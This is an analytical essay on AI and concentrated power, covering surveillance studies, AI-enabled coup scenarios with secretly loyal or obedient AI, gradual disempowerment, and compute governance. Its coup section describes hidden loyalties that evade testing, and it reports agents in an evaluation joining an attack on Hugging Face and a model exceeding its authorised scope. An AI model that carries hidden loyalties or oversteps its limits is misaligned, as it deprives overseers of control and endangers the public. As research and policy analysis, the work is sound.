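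When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimates account for permanent differences between prefectures and for changes that affected all of them at once. But another local change, such as an economic boom, could still have caused both.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a natural experiment, since whether it rains on a particular protest has little to do with the local economy or the police chief's ambitions. A thunderstorm can prevent a protest only on a day when people might otherwise have protested, so the researchers combined local weather with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest that depended on the weather still led to more purchases,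 with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which makes it less likely that the weather affected them in some other way, such as by damaging the local economy.

The effect on later unrest is harder to establish, because police buy facial recognition where they already expect trouble. A simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests, much as hospitals can seem to make people ill. Instead, Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it in places where the police had already bought more AI. In the simplest version of their estimates, the effect of such weather is roughly:

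change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × A) × W

In a prefecture where security agencies have bought an average amount of facial recognition, unrest increases by 0.92 when the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to it. Where the agencies have bought one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the increase is only 0.69, about a quarter less. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced the increase by more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that the software mattered.

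The weather is close to random, but the amount of AI the police own is not. A prefecture with more facial recognition may also have had more informers or a better-run government. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations:

- AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services had no significant effect on unrest, so a general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely explanation.
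- Past unrest did not change how strongly a prefecture responded to the weather.
- Local leaders' chances of promotion made no noticeable difference, and allowing for past police hiring hardly changed the result.

These checks make a causal effect more plausible, but they can't rule out every form of repression that the data miss. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of four versions it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The unrest data come from news reports, so police who got better at suppressing news would appear to have suppressed protest. Beraja and colleagues answer that the results were similar for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity, and so probably in how heavily the state censors them.

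The change in police staffing may matter as much as the effect on protests. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. With fewer officers on the street, there are fewer people who might refuse an order. AI safety researchers fear an extreme version of this, in which machines also replace soldiers.

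The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first contract with security agencies in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, including some for commercial customers. This was an increase of 49 per cent. The company was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, which is what Beraja and colleagues mean by "AI-tocracy". They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

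### What China sells abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tracked these exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with Feldstein's sources, searched company websites and news reports, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, closely followed by the United States with 215.

China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had restricted their sales, but the pattern for China was similar before 2018, when the first of them did so.

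Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy the technology from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased the chance of a deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points, with a margin of error nearly as large. Beraja and colleagues found no similar increase in the years before the unrest, in purchases from the United States, or among mature democracies. This fits the Chinese results, since governments seem to buy the technology when they have protesters to control.

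What happens afterwards is less clear. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more of the technology from China during unrest saw a greater decline in the quality of their elections. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused this. A ruler who decides to tighten control may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same plan. The estimated decline was about as large for countries that bought from the United States during unrest, although that estimate is less certain.

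They also report that 1 of 21 countries with many such imports later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with few. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

Public summaries can make the findings sound stronger than they are. A news site introduced an article by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman with the claim that Chinese exports "are eroding democratic institutions", which goes beyond the study's evidence. The Brookings Institution's version, also called *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, says more cautiously that China's exports can strengthen autocracy to the extent that they spread its surveillance state. It therefore recommends regulating AI trade like trade in other products with harmful effects beyond the buyer and seller.

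### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied individual systems instead of countries. They use "authoritarianism" for practices, such as punishing people before they have done anything, that can occur under any type of government. They followed six systems across ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and oversight to current use. Their sources included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalism.

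| System | Where | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data to identify security threats | Targets Uighurs and enables mass detention; expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Facial recognition in the metro | Led to the detention of 141 people over protests by 2022; expanding |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | 10 per cent error rate; reportedly no longer in use |
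| Flock Safety | United States | Reads licence plates | Weak control over searches and data sharing; expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identify suspects in public places | Wide discretion for police operators; expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Looks for welfare fraud | More false flags for non-Dutch applicants in testing; the city ended it |

Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Both kinds of government connected databases built for separate purposes. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but the police used it to arrest past protesters before major holidays. In the United States, Flock's cameras are linked to national police databases, some of which are reportedly outdated or inaccurate.

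Human review was also weak in several places. The Israeli military says analysts check whether Lavender's recommendations meet the criteria of international law, but investigative reports say they spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. American police officers have to record why they search Flock's data, but they often give reasons too vague for an auditor to use.

A system didn't have to be sophisticated to do harm, either. The IJOP collects data with advanced computer vision, but simple rules, not machine learning, determine who is detained. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is already a risk and doesn't depend on artificial general intelligence. An Oxford initiative supported their study and received funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity in the AI safety community, so in this case money from people concerned about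 catastrophe helped pay for research on present harms.

Their most surprising finding is that dividing control of a surveillance system among many parties can weaken oversight. Flock is a private company that operates in more than 6,000 American cities, and the businesses, residents' associations and individuals who use its cameras own the data they collect. These owners usually have no legal or ethical training, and they face weaker oversight rules than the police do. Informal sharing lets federal agencies obtain data that state law would otherwise keep from them. Flock can't detect abuse by its users. When something goes wrong, the company, the police and the camera's owner can each blame the others.

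Fragmentation also makes such a network hard to dismantle. Amsterdam ended SlimmeCheck with one decision after tests showed it performed worse than the existing method, but opponents of Flock have to persuade thousands of separate customers. This complicates the case for antitrust as a protection against surveillance. Breaking Flock into five companies would reduce its owners' power, but it would not make drivers any freer if the police could still search all five networks.

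The study's six systems can't represent all government AI, and they differ greatly in scale and purpose. A welfare check in Amsterdam isn't comparable in severity to a system that helps choose whom to kill. Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later research. The study therefore shows that democracies can build systems with some of the same weaknesses as those in autocracies, but not that the systems are equally dangerous.

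### Does the contrast with China excuse democracies?

Critics of the geopolitical argument say that it is too lenient on Western companies and agencies, and the trade data partly support them. Mature democracies averaged 18 deals to import surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Even in that second group, China accounted for only about a quarter of the deals, so a policy aimed solely at Chinese companies would miss most of those deals. These figures count deals, not their value, and the price is known for only about 5 per cent of them. On domestic internet freedom, Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom House Report Reveals 15th Consecutive Annual Global Internet Freedom Decline* reports that half of the 18 countries that Freedom House rated as free in 2025 had seen their scores fall.

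Defenders of the contrast between democracies and autocracies can reply that institutions determine what happens after a government buys surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in election quality in mature democracies that imported the technology from China. Sania and colleagues studied six systems, and the only one that officials formally shut down was in a democracy, after audits that the city had allowed. Residents of Xinjiang can't sue to see the IJOP's error rate. Treating Amsterdam and Xinjiang as variations on one problem could also help autocrats, who like to answer criticism by pointing to surveillance in the West.

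The reply is convincing about the present difference between the Netherlands and China, but less reassuring about countries whose institutions are weakening, because the cameras and databases remain when the government changes. The United States lost three points in Freedom House's 2025 edition because of restrictions on civic space, and Vesteinsson reports that those restrictions have persisted. The geopolitical argument does little to address Americans' worries about this, since the equipment is already in the country and much of it is American. Limits on how long agencies can keep data and whom they can share it with would help more. A government that controlled the courts could ignore those limits, but it couldn't search records that its predecessor had already deleted.

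## Scenarios of AI-enabled coups and lock-in

Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. AI safety researchers ask what would happen if a ruler could replace nearly every police officer, soldier and civil servant with a machine. No country has come close to this, so they have no cases or country scores to compare and reason from scenarios instead. They look at how people seize and keep power today and work out what would change if doing so no longer required other people's help.

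In its profile of the issue, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups. But plotters in those countries needed many helpers, so this record is weaker evidence about a world in which plotters don't. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile and works at the research organisation Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

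### The argument about coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems replace the human supporters a coup used to need.

The argument that AI could enable coups starts from the fact that nobody can rule alone. A general who wants to seize the capital needs soldiers, and a president who wants to ignore an election result needs police and officials. Any of these people can refuse, warn others or work slowly. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The possibility of refusal also deters people who might otherwise attempt a coup.

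AI could remove this check once it can do the work of soldiers and officials. A leader with machines that follow orders would no longer have to persuade thousands of people that the orders were right. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors that could give a few people control of such machines.

- **AI loyal to institutional leaders.** A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. He might do this openly, because obedience to superiors is normal in an army. But soldiers are also supposed to refuse clearly illegal orders, and a system built only to obey would not.
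- **Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, put into an AI system by design, to serve a particular person or group. The system would pass its tests and work normally for its customers until that person needed it. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems which help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could have far more capable AI than anyone else, for strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking. They wouldn't need to hide anything in the system, because it would already work for whoever was allowed to use it.

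The risk factors can reinforce one another. If one company's AI is far ahead, outsiders may lack the tools to find a secret loyalty in it. 80,000 Hours also points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene, so plotters would not have to replace a whole army.

Keeping power after a coup may require much more automation than seizing it. Someone with a few automated battalions could occupy a parliament but would still depend on the people who run the power stations, collect taxes and deliver food. A general strike could bring down such a government unless AI had taken over much of that work.

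### Economic forces and epistemic interference

The 80,000 Hours profile describes two routes to extreme concentration of power besides power grabs: economic forces and epistemic interference, meaning the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which of the three matters most.

The economic route starts with tax. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, ministers might have more to fear from offending the companies than from neglecting the public. Oil states are a partial precedent, and many are undemocratic, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who funds them, but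 Norway still needs its people to work.

A company or country might also outgrow the world, becoming richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI earns 1 per cent of world income and grows by 50 per cent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its income to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and increases by a factor of 1.5/1.03, or about 1.46, each year:

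ratio after t years = (1/99) × 1.46ᵗ

The company would match the rest of the world's income after about 12 years and earn 99 per cent of all income after about 24. But it would have to keep its monopoly throughout, while rivals tried to copy its technology and governments tried to tax it. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes "quite speculative".

Epistemic interference can be deliberate, as when a company hides what its AI can do or uses it to lobby individual legislators. It can also be accidental, if people rely on AI advisers whose training biased them towards the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much more persuasive than humans AI would become. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) has since reported that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because people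 gave real money, this is better evidence than a survey of opinions. Still, a legislator hears from many sides over months, and may be harder to persuade than a stranger deciding whether to give to charity.

Qureshi asked Hadshar why people wouldn't distrust an AI that praised the powerful. Hadshar replied that people had learned to trust parts of the internet, and that events might move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She thought extremely unreliable AI might do less damage, because people would stop using it. She worried more about what journalists and the Supreme Court would rely on than about what the general public would.

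In the future Hadshar imagines, the United States still holds elections. Political parties choose candidates with biased AI from large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the best handouts to people who no longer have jobs. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This is close to what neo-Brandeisians fear about private power. The main difference is that in Hadshar's scenario the public has also lost its economic leverage.

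### Losing influence without a ruler

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without anyone plotting it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

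Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work instead, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Competition could bring this about even if nobody wanted it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers pay social security contributions for human workers but not for AI, and a company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train a person. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes automation even more attractive. Companies that profit from automation can then spend money to influence politics and culture.

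Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over the economy. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities.

Power might end up with AI systems instead of a small group of people, which would fall outside Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration. More competition, the usual remedy for monopoly, could make this outcome more likely by forcing every company to automate faster.

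*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. This is a serious problem for the absolute version, because AI needs chip factories, electricity and political stability, which a country whose people can't afford food may not be able to provide. The relative version is more plausible, because the economy would be growing and most people might have little to complain about.

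### Why such a regime might last

Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had all fallen eventually. Hadshar answered that other countries had conquered Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single power that ruled the world would have no rivals.

Dictators also die, and their successors often change course, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely, and that strikes would no longer threaten it. Several great powers might even achieve lock-in together, if they could agree to divide the world's resources and have AI systems enforce the deal forever. Hadshar says it isn't clear that this will be technically possible.

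These arguments explain how AI could block the ways past societies have escaped entrenched rule, but a permanent regime would have to block all of them. The ruling group might quarrel, or its AI might fail. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that it isn't clear whether a state that won an AI race could stay internally stable. It is therefore harder to make the case for lock-in than to show that a coup is possible.

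*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts giving AI authority over important decisions as permanent disempowerment only if people can no longer take the decisions back, replace the system or change the arrangement. This test is more practical because researchers can check whether those options still exist long before anyone knows whether a regime will last forever.

### The assumptions behind each route

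The most important assumptions in these scenarios are that AI will automate a broad range of work, that one group will have a large lead in capability, and that AI will obey whoever operates it. The scenarios depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

| Route | Broad automation | Large lead | Obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with AI loyal to a leader | In the army and government | Not needed | Essential |
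| Coup with secretly loyal AI | In the institution to be seized | Makes the loyalty harder to detect | Essential |
| Power grab through exclusive access | Less important than great ability in a few fields | Essential | Essential |
| Governments dependent on AI revenue | Across the economy | Not needed | Needed if people are to benefit |
| Outgrowing the world | Across the economy | Essential, for years | Essential |
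| Epistemic interference | Only in information and advice | Helpful | Needed for deliberate manipulation, not for accidental bias |
| Gradual disempowerment | Across the economy, state and culture | Not needed | Not needed |

Amadori and colleagues use similar assumptions to sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Supporters of the "dominance" doctrine expect the first group with superintelligent AI to overpower everyone else. Supporters of the "extinction" doctrine agree that such AI would be this powerful but expect humans to lose control of it. Supporters of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without transforming civilisation. They can still worry about concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, so not every route to concentrated power depends on superintelligence.

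Forecasts are a weak guide to when broad automation might arrive. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. They gave the same chance of automating all human occupations by 2116, although the two questions sound alike.

A large lead is most likely to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Amadori and colleagues describe how whoever has the best AI researchers would pull further ahead if progress depended only on how good those researchers were. AI companies now report progress towards this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

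OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents were better at engineering than at research. Although AI is doing more of the research, an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI does not yet show a runaway acceleration. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

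The gaps between leading developers also look small. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 53 in early September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 overtook it with 58 by the end of the month. Xiaomi says its best open model scores 46.3. This counts against scenarios that require one company to stay far ahead for years.

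Like market shares, however, public rankings miss models that companies have not released. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by such a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Companies could have equally capable models and still have far more capable AI than courts, parliaments and journalists do.

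The evidence on whether AI systems obey is mixed. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A coup that relied on systems like these would be very risky for its planners, because the systems might not obey.

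In a comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that someone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it, so he might hand power to the AI instead. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and cause an AI takeover.

AI models may also refuse to help. Martorell and colleagues found that refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent of requests for one model to 35 per cent for another, so a plotter refused by one model could try another. Models were more likely to refuse power-shifting requests set in government. They tested only single requests for advice, with the models' reasoning switched off, which is very different from commanding an army. People who control a model's training could also remove its refusals, so refusals are better protection against ordinary users than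 against the insiders in the coup scenarios.

### Would power stay distributed?

The simplest objection is that these scenarios are speculative. Safety researchers reply that waiting for observations would mean acting too late. This justifies studying the danger but is not evidence of how large it is, since one could defend almost any frightening story in the same way.

80,000 Hours itself gives reasons why power might remain distributed. AI may reach a limit in important skills such as persuasion, or the feedback from AI-led research may be weak. Competition could give ordinary people access to better and better models. Most powerful people would also have strong reason to resist a takeover by a tiny group, since they would lose out. But they can resist only if they see what is happening and can act together, which epistemic interference would make harder. People already in authority could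 also remove safeguards that got in their way.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that institutions may not adapt to AI as they have to other technologies, because AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up people. In the paper's thought experiment, the technological and political changes of the past century happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

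Rules require some institutional delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days in advance, and a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. Legislatures can change such rules beforehand, and officials can use AI to work faster. The reply also depends on technology accelerating as much as predicted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases this prediction on AI's total capacity for mental work growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, but accepts that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

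Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) dispute the expected speed of AI-driven change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, then people and organisations have to adopt it and change how they work, and each stage takes time. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities, so they leave open how much weight to put on faster scenarios.

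*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption may be slow in safety-critical fields, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to gradual disempowerment and to the idea that AI companies will soon pay most taxes, because both require AI to spread through the whole economy. Slow adoption would give voters and legislatures decades to respond. It also makes an automated army less likely in the near future, though a government in a hurry might skip some of the usual precautions.

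A group with exclusive access to an AI doesn't need it to spread. A company could use a new model internally on the day it finished training, while hospitals and banks were still testing the previous one. Slow adoption elsewhere might even widen the company's lead. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model in a laboratory still has to act on the world, where experiments take time and people can resist. The disagreement is then about how much a small group could achieve with superior planning, persuasion and hacking alone, and nobody has good evidence on that.

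In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they explain that slow diffusion supports their claims about jobs, but that their case on safety rests on resilience, meaning many defences against misuse spread across society. They think restricting AI to a few trusted actors is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. This gives them some common ground with people who fear coups, since such restrictions also create exclusive access. The two groups differ on how ready society is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says of preparation for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

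### From a possible route to a probability

A threat model describes, step by step, how a harm could come about. It can show that a route is coherent and where someone could block it. A coup with secretly loyal AI would require an insider to create the loyalty, testers to miss it, an army to deploy the system, and the remaining humans to fail to stop it. Auditors can work on detecting the loyalty without knowing who the insider might be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that each step needs its own evidence, and that blocking one step lowers the risk from that route but leaves other routes open.

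Threat models don't measure how likely the harm is. Suppose a route to the harm has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is about 3 per cent, but it rises to about 59 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance. Reasonable people could defend either set of numbers, because nobody has observed most of the steps. Vivid details can make a scenario feel more convincing, even though each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely.

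Expert surveys don't solve the problem either. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked about the centralisation of power in general, and its example was three large companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. That could happen even if none of the three assumptions behind the coup scenarios were true. 80,000 Hours says only that the probability of extreme concentration is "high enough to be very concerning", which is a judgement about how much risk to accept as well as about the evidence.

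## Measurements of computing power, read as harm and as lever

Analysts know roughly how many AI chips exist, who makes and owns them, and where many of the data centres are, though they can't measure the probability of an AI-enabled coup. AI ethics and AI safety researchers draw nearly opposite conclusions from this data. The AI Now Institute wants to break the hold that a few companies have over compute. Many safety researchers want governments to make use of that hold, because a handful of chip makers and cloud companies is easier to regulate than everyone who writes software.

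### Who controls compute

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Its share of this market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares include chips for phones and televisions, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

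Ownership of the finished chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owns the most, mainly because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI can't trace every chip, so these are estimates.

The wider cloud market shows no such trend. Amazon had 26 per cent of it in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined 61 per cent is about a percentage point lower than a year earlier, judging by the changes reported in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). SpaceX and Anthropic have entered the top ten with 3 and 2 per cent. The two trends are compatible because AI accounts for only about a third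 of cloud spending, and Meta owns a lot of AI compute without being a large cloud provider.

The developers that spend the most on compute don't necessarily own it. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, studied where nine cloud providers, with about 70 per cent of the world market, have their computing capacity. They counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. Of those countries, 24 had the infrastructure to train AI models. The count covers only public clouds, so a country missing from it may still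 have a government supercomputer or private data centres.

### Compute as a source of dependence

In *Computational Power and AI*, a guide published by the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West (2023) argue that control of compute affects who can build AI, what they build and who profits. Start-ups can't avoid depending on the cloud companies by using older chips, because training a large model on them would cost at least 33 times as much. Universities have fallen so far behind that the largest academic model used 1 per cent of the compute that went into the largest industry model.

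Software adds to the dependence, because programmers have spent years building tools on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and anyone who switches to another company's chips has to replace them. Vipra and Myers West would separate Nvidia's chips from its software or require the software to work with rival chips. They would also stop cloud companies from designing chips. They are wary of subsidies. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for American chipmaking, but it could strengthen TSMC, whose new factory in Arizona moves some production to the United States without creating a new competitor.

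Vipra and Myers West wrote during a severe chip shortage. OpenAI's compute has since grown about seventeenfold in two years, so the shortage did not stop a company with rich backers. But OpenAI grew by renting compute, which supports their claim about dependence more than their claim that newcomers are locked out.

Countries can be dependent too, and Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels: where the data centre is, which country's company owns it, and which country's company supplied the chips. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt full of Nvidia chips is German by location but American by ownership and chip supplier. Germany can tax and inspect it, while the United States can order Amazon to hand over data stored abroad and can restrict exports of the next generation of chips.

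Renting compute from abroad may still be sensible, since most countries also import their aircraft. Lehdonvirta, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, says one option for Britain is to keep using American clouds and manage the dependence politically. Britain's intelligence services reportedly already store secrets on Amazon's platform. Competition between Amazon and Microsoft protects such a customer from high prices, but not from a US government decision that binds both companies. If that government could cut the customer off at will, its power to do so would be domination in Pettit's sense.

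### Compute as a way to govern AI

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from the same facts about Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They argue that rules about how people use AI can't prevent the worst harms, because a finished model runs on relatively few chips and thieves can copy it. Governments therefore also need to oversee how developers build the most capable models. The researchers give four reasons why compute is easier to oversee than anything else that goes into a model.

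- **Detectability.** Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips with their server draw 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Its building may cover several football fields and needs permits and a large power connection. But a satellite image doesn't show what the computers are doing, and some data centres may be underground.
- **Excludability.** Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict a new encryption method for that reason. Two people can't use the same chip's full capacity at once, however, and whoever has the chip can disconnect a user.
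- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. There is no comparable measure of how good a company's engineers are.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** A government can reach most of the industry through a few companies, and a developer that these companies refuse to supply can't easily find or build a substitute.

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways to use these properties. Governments could monitor AI development, for instance by having cloud companies report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could allocate compute to researchers or to defensive uses of AI. They could also enforce rules through the chips, for instance with chips that cannot be linked into large clusters or that stop working without a valid licence. In the most drastic version, a large training run would start only after several parties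 had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Many of these ideas are sketches, and the contributors disagree about which are desirable.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Several laws use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The 2023 US executive order on AI set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier models uses the same threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge describes compute as a useful proxy for deciding which systems to test before release.

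Sastry and colleagues give the figures needed to work out what 10²⁶ operations cost. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second, developers achieve about 30 per cent of that in practice, and renting one costs about $5.60 an hour:

990 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 2.97 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.97 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 93.5 million chip-hours

93.5 million × $5.60 ≈ $524 million

They say that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, but their figures give about that cost for GPT-4, which used a fifth as many operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 43,000 chips, drawing roughly 55 megawatts. No university or ordinary start-up could train at this scale by accident, and the training would be hard to hide.

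But the threshold is now low for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of them used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that a developer put all of that compute into a single training run.

| Developer | Compute (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2.2 |
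| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6.3 |

No developer would do this. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its customers, and much of the rest went to experiments. The table still shows that all five are far above the scale at which the rule begins to apply.

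The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to danger. The 2023 order set a limit a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might help someone design a weapon. Changes after training can also affect how dangerous a model is, as when researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single chip.

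### Where the two approaches conflict

A government that regulates AI through chokepoints depends on those chokepoints remaining. If many more companies and countries made advanced chips, customers would have more choice, but a developer that one supplier refused could buy from another. An international register would also need every manufacturer to cooperate, since a single factory outside the system could supply anyone who wanted to avoid registration.

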